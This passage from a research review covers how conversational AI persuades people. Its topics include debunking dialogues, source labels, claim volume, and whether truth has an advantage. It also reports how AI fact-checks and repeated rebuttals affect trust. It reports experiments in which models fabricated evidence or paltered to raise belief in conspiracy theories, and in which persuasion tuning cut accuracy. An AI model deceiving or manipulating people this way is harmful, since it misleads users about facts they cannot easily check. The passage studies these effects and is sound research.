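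The first reply therefore produces most of the dialogue's effect. The researchers estimate that one message had 79% of that effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Fewer people also dropped out with the single message (0.8%) than with the dialogue (5.1%). Counting everyone who left as unmoved narrows the gap between their effects from 2.8 to 2.2 points.

This comparison tests the value of conversation but not of tailoring, because the AI had tailored the single message too. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both. They asked 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about politics in schools, then had GPT-4 argue against each person's position. GPT-4 used one of four methods:

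- a generic message
- a message fitted to the person's background, including age, religion and party
- a six-turn conversation that argued directly for the other side
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own doubts and experiences

The first three methods had similar effects, moving opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, although Argyle and colleagues had expected each method to work better than the one before. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so any extra benefit from tailoring or conversation was probably small.

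The poor result for motivational interviewing supports the content explanation, since the AI offered no arguments of its own in those conversations. The result for tailoring is harder to apply to conspiracy theories, because in a debunking dialogue the AI has the person's actual reasons to respond to. Demographic details, such as that someone is a 50-year-old Catholic Republican, don't show why that person wants less immigration.

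The dialogue did better than a list of facts after the two shootings, but the HPV chatbot did no better than a leaflet, so comparisons with standard texts do not show how much this kind of tailoring matters. A direct test would give some believers a message that the AI had written for someone else who believed the same theory. If that message worked equally well, the tailoring would be unnecessary.

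Better arguments did not reliably improve people's feelings about their opponents either. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. Participants' opinions of their opponents improved significantly only after the conversations about schools, in which the AI often argued for tolerance.

### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

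Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no detectable difference in persuasion between replies attributed to an AI and replies attributed to a human expert. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, but some of the 955 participants were told they were talking with an AI and others with an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. If the replies worked because people defer to machines, they should have been less persuasive when attributed to a human.

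Many participants believed the label. Of those told they were talking with an expert, 45% later described talking with a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. But "expert" suggests knowledge as well as being human, so the experiment does not show how participants would have responded if told they were talking with an ordinary person. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5% compared with 42.7%), but counting dropouts as unmoved did not change the conclusion.

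Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that AI rebuttals reduced belief more when people thought they were talking with a human. They studied 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rebuttals, but some people thought they were talking with a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by 7.1 points among those who knew they were talking with an AI, and by about 5.9 points more among those who thought their partner was human.

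The size of that difference is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and nobody in the AI group could be excluded for that reason. The people who remained in the human group may have been more trusting, and so easier to persuade, than those in the AI group. The excluded people were similar in age, education and starting belief, but the researchers did not compare how trusting they were.

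People rated partners labeled human as more neutral than partners labeled AI, the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues had expected. In a statistical analysis, this accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the labels. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, so they may have called their partner neutral because they had been persuaded.

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI does not always change how much it persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 13.1 points when the chatbot carried an AI label and by 12.6 points without one. The experiment ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points either way. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade people did reduce its effect. *Just the Facts* detected no such loss, but its margin of error includes a loss of up to about 6 points, so the two results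 do not conflict.

#### A warning about political bias

Telling people that the AI favours the party they oppose is more damaging. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic claim they believed but most academic economists reject, such as "tax cuts pay for themselves". Beforehand, some saw no warning, some read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, and the rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this last warning also described political donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and included a photo of him with a leading politician from that party.

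Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. Among people who had agreed strongly at the start, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% with the strongest warning. The milder warning about the other party reduced the effect by 23%, and both partisan warnings reduced it more than the general one did.

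The 28% may understate how much the warning reduced the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people because they agreed with a misconception, and had no comparison group that chatted about something unrelated, so some of the 1.20-point fall was probably regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.20 points, the true effect would be 1.00 points, and the warning's 0.34-point reduction would be 34% of it.

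The researchers used another LLM to compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than those who saw none, so they did not simply ignore a source they distrusted. They were not clearly more dismissive, but they were less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again.

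#### When people don't argue back

Experiments by Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung found the opposite pattern. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes conversations about matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some people thought they were talking with another participant. Those who knew they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI has no real opinion or has a fixed position, so there seems little point in trying to persuade it. Tomaino's account does not give the size of the effect.

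An AI label can make a rebuttal more persuasive in one experiment and less persuasive in another because it can lead people to expect different things. People who expect a machine with no stake in the question may see no reason to argue, while those who expect it to favour their opponents or try to manipulate them have a reason to resist. The topic probably matters too. Few facts could settle when to exercise, so a person's readiness to defend an opinion may matter more on that question than in an argument about the moon landing.

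In both studies, people argued back more when they were persuaded less. This doesn't establish that arguing back protects people from persuasion, because people who remain unconvinced also have more to argue about. Ballot and colleagues found no significant difference in counterarguing between their two labels, even though one persuaded people more. In *Just the Facts*, presenting the conversation as a debate, which might be expected to encourage arguing, also did not detectably weaken the effect.

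Trust in AI does make a difference, as the 2024 study had already found. Costello and colleagues combined that study's two experiments with the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, for a total of 2,594 people. Each extra point on a seven-point trust scale went with about 2.1 more points of belief reduction, but even people one standard deviation below average in trust reduced their belief by 10.7 points. So a source's reputation can change how much a rebuttal achieves, but people do not need much trust in AI to respond to its evidence.

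### Quantity and speed

Evidence from anyone can persuade, but an AI can supply much more of it in a few minutes. Early comparisons with human persuaders did not show much benefit from this ability. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found essentially no average difference between LLMs and humans (a standardised effect of 0.02). Their search ended in May 2025, and the studies tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages, so the AI had no chance to benefit from its speed in conversation.

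Newer models in live conversation are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for it. The researchers did not tell them which. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI raised it.

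| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at points in their earlier conversations. They then used 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

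The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

The coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

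The limits reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, including inaccurate ones, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

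Still, slowing the AI not only changed the number of claims but also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood. Their ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far, which suggests that information mattered most. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and length.

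This is probably consistent with *Just the Facts*, in which telling the AI to be brief did not detectably reduce persuasion, because that instruction only reduced claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation. In the study that slowed the AI, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so the same proportional increase in claims adds about the same amount of persuasion. Cutting claims from 37 to 12 reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. At that rate, cutting them from 26 to 18 would reduce it by only about 1.4 points, far too little for *Just the Facts* to detect reliably. The estimate is rough because one study measured opinions about policy and the other measured belief in conspiracy theories.

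It is not clear why more claims persuade more people. Each one may add a little evidence. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments are. Only in the last case would the AI persuade people without their needing to weigh its evidence.

The tie with the slowed AI supports the idea that humans could do as well if they could deliver comparable evidence. The experiment may have understated what prepared humans can do, because they could not paste in text or start typing while their partner was writing. Friends and doctors may also have advantages that a stranger on a screen lacks.

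In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. It raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

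Opinions about policy also drifted back. Among people who answered again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The share of the effect that remained was at least as large for the AI as for the humans, so there was no sign that the AI's rapid, claim-heavy style produced less lasting changes of mind.

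## Does the truth have an advantage?

An AI that can rebut a false belief with dozens of claims in a few minutes can defend one just as quickly. There is still a hopeful argument that easy persuasion will favour the truth. True claims have more and better evidence behind them than false ones, and people can tell strong arguments from weak ones. So when both sides can argue with little effort, there should be a truth advantage, meaning that arguing for a true claim persuades more than equally skilled arguing for a false one.

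This argument depends on persuaders using only evidence that exists. An AI can also invent evidence, and listeners then have to recognise what is made up, often on subjects they know little about. The argument also depends on an AI being right when it tries to tell the truth.

### The same theories argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. Because everyone started out unsure, the researchers could compare the effects of arguing for and against without also comparing believers with sceptics. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the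 theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The standard version's safeguards made little difference, since it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. The third experiment told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims.

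| AI | People | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Share of its supporting claims that were false (for, against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5%, 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8%, 4.5% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9%, 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the difference between the rise and the fall was small enough that it could be due to chance. The AI used false claims two to five times as often when it argued for the theories as when it argued against them, and it was just as persuasive.

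Very large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The rating scale accounts for some of this difference, because people who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points and people who started below 40 could not fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, with a standard deviation of about 11, so roughly a third of participants had no room for a 40-point rise and a tenth had no room for a 40-point fall. Among people with enough room, the shares would be about 18% when the AI argued against the theory and 10% when it argued for it. That gap is still sizeable, and debunking again produced more large changes in the fourth experiment.

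### Can people tell when an AI is wrong?

Participants' opinions of the AI gave little sign that they had noticed the claims it invented. In the first experiment, people trusted AI more after either kind of conversation, and the increase was slightly larger among those it had misled. In the first two experiments, people also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theories. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, people rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher when it argued against the theories. In their discussion, they mention only the ratings that favoured the misleading AI. Because the results conflict, they are poor evidence that people prefer an AI that misleads them.

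Quiz questions are a cleaner test because they have known answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a person paid to persuade, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong.

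This difference overstates the truth's advantage, because many people would have answered correctly without help. If people working alone got 71% right, Claude would have changed about 17 answers in every 100 in each direction, and the truth would have had no advantage. Claude beat the human persuaders by 3.5 percentage points when steering people toward right answers and by 10.3 points when steering them toward wrong ones. But the humans already succeeded 85% of the time with right answers, so Claude had less room to beat them there.

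People can learn that an AI is unreliable if someone tells them when it has been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to rely on the AI that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

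Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when people were already very confident in their answers. Perhaps confident people more often knew something they could check the AI's argument against. The researchers had chosen questions that people usually find difficult, which made a truth advantage hard to find. In a trial run, students answered 47% correctly, about the same as guessing. But people often consult an AI because they don't know the answer, so the difficulty is realistic. The persuaders' success was most closely associated with flattery, which doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

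### Misleading with true statements

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. This is their clearest evidence that the truth can have an advantage, though they did not preregister this experiment separately.

Part of the advantage arose because the AI changed sides. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. When the researchers compared the two directions using only conversations in which GPT-4o would have argued for the theory if asked, the truth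 advantage was 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1).

So an AI can promote a false theory fairly well without saying much that is false. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering, and fact-checking each statement would not catch it. For example, someone promoting the theory that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks can truthfully say that a third skyscraper collapsed that day although no plane had hit it, but leave out that debris from one of the towers had started fires there that burned for hours.

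Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. Suppose investigators have found 20 independent facts about an event. Five are each twice as likely if a conspiracy theory is true, and 15 are each twice as likely if it is false. Someone who initially gives the theory a 50% chance and hears all 20 facts should lower that to about 0.1%. Someone who hears only the five supporting facts, and takes them for a fair sample, will raise it to 97%. A listener who knows that the speaker mentions only helpful facts should hardly change their estimate, because a speaker could find a few suggestive facts for almost any theory. People therefore need to judge whether the AI's facts are true and also how it chose them, which they can't learn by checking the claims one at a time.

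An instruction to be accurate protects people only if whoever controls the AI includes it, and someone running a disinformation campaign would leave it out.

### Four newer models

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four of the most advanced models then available, with permission to invent evidence. Three were at least as good at promoting conspiracy theories as GPT-4o had been:

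| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Share of false claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Claude raised belief the most of the three models while making the fewest false claims, so a higher share of falsehoods did not make a model more persuasive. They also wrote about twice as many words per conversation as standard GPT-4o, which may help explain their larger effects.

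When told to promote the theories, the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore make a capable model favor accuracy regardless of the user's instructions. The other three developers had not done this, or had done it less effectively.

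### What people would post

In the same experiment, the truth had a much larger advantage in what people said they would share. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for the theories, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 8.8, 8.5 and 4.1 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

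Costello and colleagues report that debunking changed posts 28 times as much as promotion did, but that figure includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to promote the theory. In conversations where it followed its instructions, the ratio was about three.

People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately consider plausible, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Debunking had the larger effect on posting even among people whose own belief had not moved toward the AI's position, which supports this explanation. But nobody actually posted anything, and participants could probably guess that the researchers did not want them to spread conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues reply that any wish to please the researchers should have affected beliefs too, yet beliefs moved readily in both directions.

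### Correcting people after misleading them

Everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a theory received a correction before leaving. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood it. Then they talked with a second AI, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below that level.

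These results show that people can be talked out of beliefs an AI has just given them. They do not show that true claims persuade better than false ones under equal conditions, because the correction came last, with a warning that discredited the first AI and a list of what it had said. A fairer test would use both orders, with the debunking AI going first for some people and second for others, and would give no warning in either.

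In the fourth experiment, the second conversation also followed debunking, and belief in the theories stayed down. So a second conversation doesn't simply undo the one before it. But the second AI's task was to rebut false claims, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect of debunking would last if the second AI argued for the theories.

The misleading conversation may also have kept some of its effect after the correction. People who heard only the case against their theory in the first two experiments lowered their belief by 12 or 13 points, while people who were misled and then corrected ended only 3 to 6 points below where they started. This looks like the continued influence of misinformation found in older experiments, although the correction and the original debunking used different instructions. Outside the laboratory, few people would get such a thorough correction within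 minutes.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Making an AI more persuasive may make it less truthful, even if no one asks it to lie. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 LLMs argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

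Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. When the researchers gave this instruction to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The March 2025 version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. They estimate that an AI combining every persuasive method would move opinions by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

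Falsehoods don't seem to make AI models more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model asked for many facts may run out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model to fabricate information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

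These results also mean that inaccuracy did little to reduce persuasion. They are compatible with GPT-4o becoming much less persuasive when it had to be accurate while promoting conspiracy theories. On most policy questions, there are many true claims on both sides, so an AI can replace a false claim with a true one. It has fewer accurate claims to choose from when it argues for a false theory.

Inaccurate claims did not make chatbots less persuasive in election campaigns either. Lin and others instructed chatbots to stick to facts and tested them on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that most of the claims were accurate, but that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing candidates, across countries and models. About a third of the effect on voters remained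 a month later. People were somewhat on guard, since they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In the US experiment, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris was more accurate than the one arguing for Trump, and it also moved Trump's supporters further toward Harris than the other moved her supporters toward Trump. A truth advantage would produce this pattern, but so could differences between the candidates or their supporters, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

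### When an AI fact-check is wrong

An AI meant to be truthful can still mislead people when it can't determine the answer. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks written by people.

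ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. But it labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, with four labeled false and uncertain answers on the other 13. Seeing these fact-checks did not improve discernment, which fell by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, a change that could be chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

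When ChatGPT wrongly called true headlines false, belief in them fell by 12.8 points. When it hedged on false headlines, belief in them rose by 9.1 points, though this result comes from only two headlines. People may have taken a reply like "I don't have any information on whether this has happened" as a sign that the story could be true.

DeVerna calls that version of ChatGPT "now outdated" in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. The model often hedged because it had no information about a news event, and an AI that searches the web can look the event up. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later tested how well 15 models matched the verdicts of the fact-checking site PolitiFact on more than 6,000 claims. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, standard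 models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and reasoning models did little better. Web search helped only moderately.

That test probably understates how well the models could check facts. PolitiFact has six verdicts, so a model that called a claim "half true" when the site had called it "mostly true" was marked wrong. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90, but the summaries included the verdicts, so a model could copy the answer. The newest models in the test date from March 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

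Better models should make fewer of the errors that misled readers in the headline experiment, but they won't necessarily make readers better at noticing the errors that remain. Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) compared AI explanations with a search engine for checking claims, and found that the explanations helped people except when they were convincingly wrong. As errors become rarer, people will also have fewer chances to learn that an AI can be wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people became wary of a bad adviser only when they could see its mistakes.

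## Exhaustion: general doubt, weaker conviction and refusal to listen

If people often can't tell a sound AI rebuttal from an unsound one, they may grow tired of rebuttals altogether. Most experiments on AI persuasion would not detect this, because they measure one belief after one conversation that people were paid to have.

### General doubt

Hoes and colleagues, who found that common measures against misinformation also lower belief in true claims, ran their experiments in 2022 with 2,008 Americans, 2,147 Poles and 1,972 people in Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook posts carrying a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. They then rated three true statements and two invented ones from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Here are the American results for two of the messages, compared with a control group:

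| Message | Change in belief in false claims | Change in belief in true claims | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming who had made the false claim | −0.352 | −0.106 | +0.246 |
| News coverage of the threat of misinformation | −0.142 | −0.125 | +0.017 |

The change in discernment is the third column minus the second. Both the fact-checks and the news coverage lowered belief in false claims, but the news coverage lowered belief in true claims by almost as much, so readers became more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. Only the fact-checks improved discernment in the United States, and the news coverage made it worse in Poland.

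Hoes and colleagues also designed a gentler version of each message, such as news coverage explaining that misinformation is rare. The gentler versions did no better than the originals in almost every comparison, perhaps because the changes were too subtle. More than a third of the American participants could not correctly answer a question about what they had just read.

Even a message that improves discernment can do more harm than good when false news is rare. Suppose someone reads 1,000 news stories, of which 10 are false, and believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. A warning lowers these shares to 75% and 30%. Discernment, the gap between the two shares, has improved by five percentage points, but the reader now rejects about 50 more true stories in order to avoid believing one false one. Such a low share of false stories is realistic, since research on Americans' news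 habits has found that misinformation makes up less than 1% of what people read. However, this count treats all mistakes as equally bad, and believing one false story about a cancer treatment could matter more than rejecting 50 forgettable true ones.

General warnings about misinformation may make people doubt true news more than specific rebuttals do. In *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) asked 1,305 Americans to rate the credibility of four true news items from 0 to 100. Beforehand, some read a false article, some read it with a fact-check after it, and some read a warning that misinformation is everywhere. A control group read about the restoration of a painting. The false article and the warning both made true news seem less credible, but the article followed by a fact-check had no significant effect.

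That result does not contradict the finding by Hoes and colleagues that a fact-check slightly lowered belief in true claims, an effect equivalent to about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. With roughly 260 people in each group, the experiment by van der Meer and colleagues had a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. A later experiment on warnings, *Striking the balance between fake and real*, found no overall effect on discernment. Whether its warnings made people doubt accurate information depended on how much they already trusted the media.

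A debunking dialogue is more like a fact-check than a general warning, because it answers one person's reasons for one belief. But an AI sometimes adds general advice about reliable sources and withholding judgement, as the model in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* did after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Such advice might make people more careful or make them doubt everything.

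The debunking experiments mostly can't show whether people learned to weigh evidence or became suspicious of every claim put to them. In the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a dialogue about one conspiracy theory also lowered belief in others, which either change could explain. To find out which had happened, the researchers would have needed to ask about unrelated true claims as well.

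### A month of AI fact-checks

The closest test is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), in which 67 people judged whether news headlines paired with images were real or fake. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, they judged four items alone and then discussed them with GPT-4o, which looked up the headlines online and argued for the correct answer. Afterwards they judged new items without help.

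With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But on the new items, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The decline came almost entirely from fake items that people took to be real, so if anything they had become too trusting. A month of AI rebuttals had not made them doubt true news, since their accuracy on real items hardly changed.

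Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the AI or were mentally tired by the end of a session. Accuracy at the start of a session fell much less over the month, by 6.8 points, and that fall could be due to chance. If tiredness was the cause, exhaustion may make people more credulous rather than more doubtful. People tend to assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and a tired reader may not make the effort to be suspicious.

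The experiment cannot show that the AI caused the decline, because everyone used it. People who judged news items for 40 minutes without an AI might have become just as careless by the third session, and the later items may have been harder. The study was also small. Of the original 105 participants, 28 dropped out and another 10 were excluded for failing attention checks.

### Weaker conviction

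Losing confidence is an improvement for someone who was too sure. A person is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims they are 90% sure of are true, about 70% of those they are 70% sure of are true, and so on. One way to score this is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between that number and the person's stated probability, and average the results. A lower score is better.

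Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of 100 claims, but only 70 are true. Their score is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

If rebuttals lower the person's confidence to 70%, the score improves to 0.21. If the rebuttals keep coming and confidence falls to 50%, the score returns to 0.25, this time because the person knows too little about which claims to rely on rather than being too sure of them. For someone who was 90% sure and right 90% of the time, even the fall to 70% worsens the score, from 0.09 to 0.13.

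To judge whether a loss of confidence is good or bad, researchers therefore need to know whether people were right to begin with. Believers in false conspiracy theories were too sure, so the debunking dialogues improved their calibration. On quiz questions, however, Claude talked people out of right answers as well as wrong ones. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did, and weakened their belief in true information.

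Many experiments can't detect such losses because they record only whether people change sides. They would record no change in someone whose confidence in a true claim fell from 95% to 55%. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* proposes measuring separately whether a person's position reverses and how much the strength of their belief changes.

Political opinions are harder to judge because there are no agreed correct answers to check them against. GPT-4 could make people less confident in their political views but not more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions to argue, made people more confident, so the effect may depend on whether the AI is instructed to weaken confidence. If every conversation with an AI had the effect GPT-4 had, people who had many of them would gradually lose their firm opinions, however good their reasons for holding them.

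### Refusal to listen

An AI rebuttal can't change anyone's mind if they refuse to hear it. In early 2026 Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk with them. The conversation would be with either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, whose aim was either to inform them or to persuade them. They gave their reactions on seven-point scales:

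| Reaction | AI instead of a human (US, UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02, −0.03 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38, +0.50 | +0.42, +0.56 |
| Feeling that the contact threatens their freedom to decide | +0.19, +0.27 | +0.87, +0.79 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55, +0.48 | +0.38, +0.40 |

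Using an AI did not measurably change people's willingness to take part, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. But willingness was already low, averaging 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Many people did not want to talk with *anyone* from the other side. The AI's main harm came afterwards, when people said they would be more inclined to avoid future campaigns and thought worse of the organisation that had sent it. A campaign would not detect either effect by counting only how many people joined the conversation.

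Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to object to both AI and attempts to persuade them, and to object even more strongly when the two were combined than the separate effects would suggest. They found no sign of this in the United States. In Britain, using an AI increased objections less when the aim was already persuasion. An AI may also suit some people who would otherwise avoid political arguments. The more British participants said they avoided political conversations, the more favourably they viewed talking with an AI compared with a human. The American results showed the same pattern but could be due to chance.

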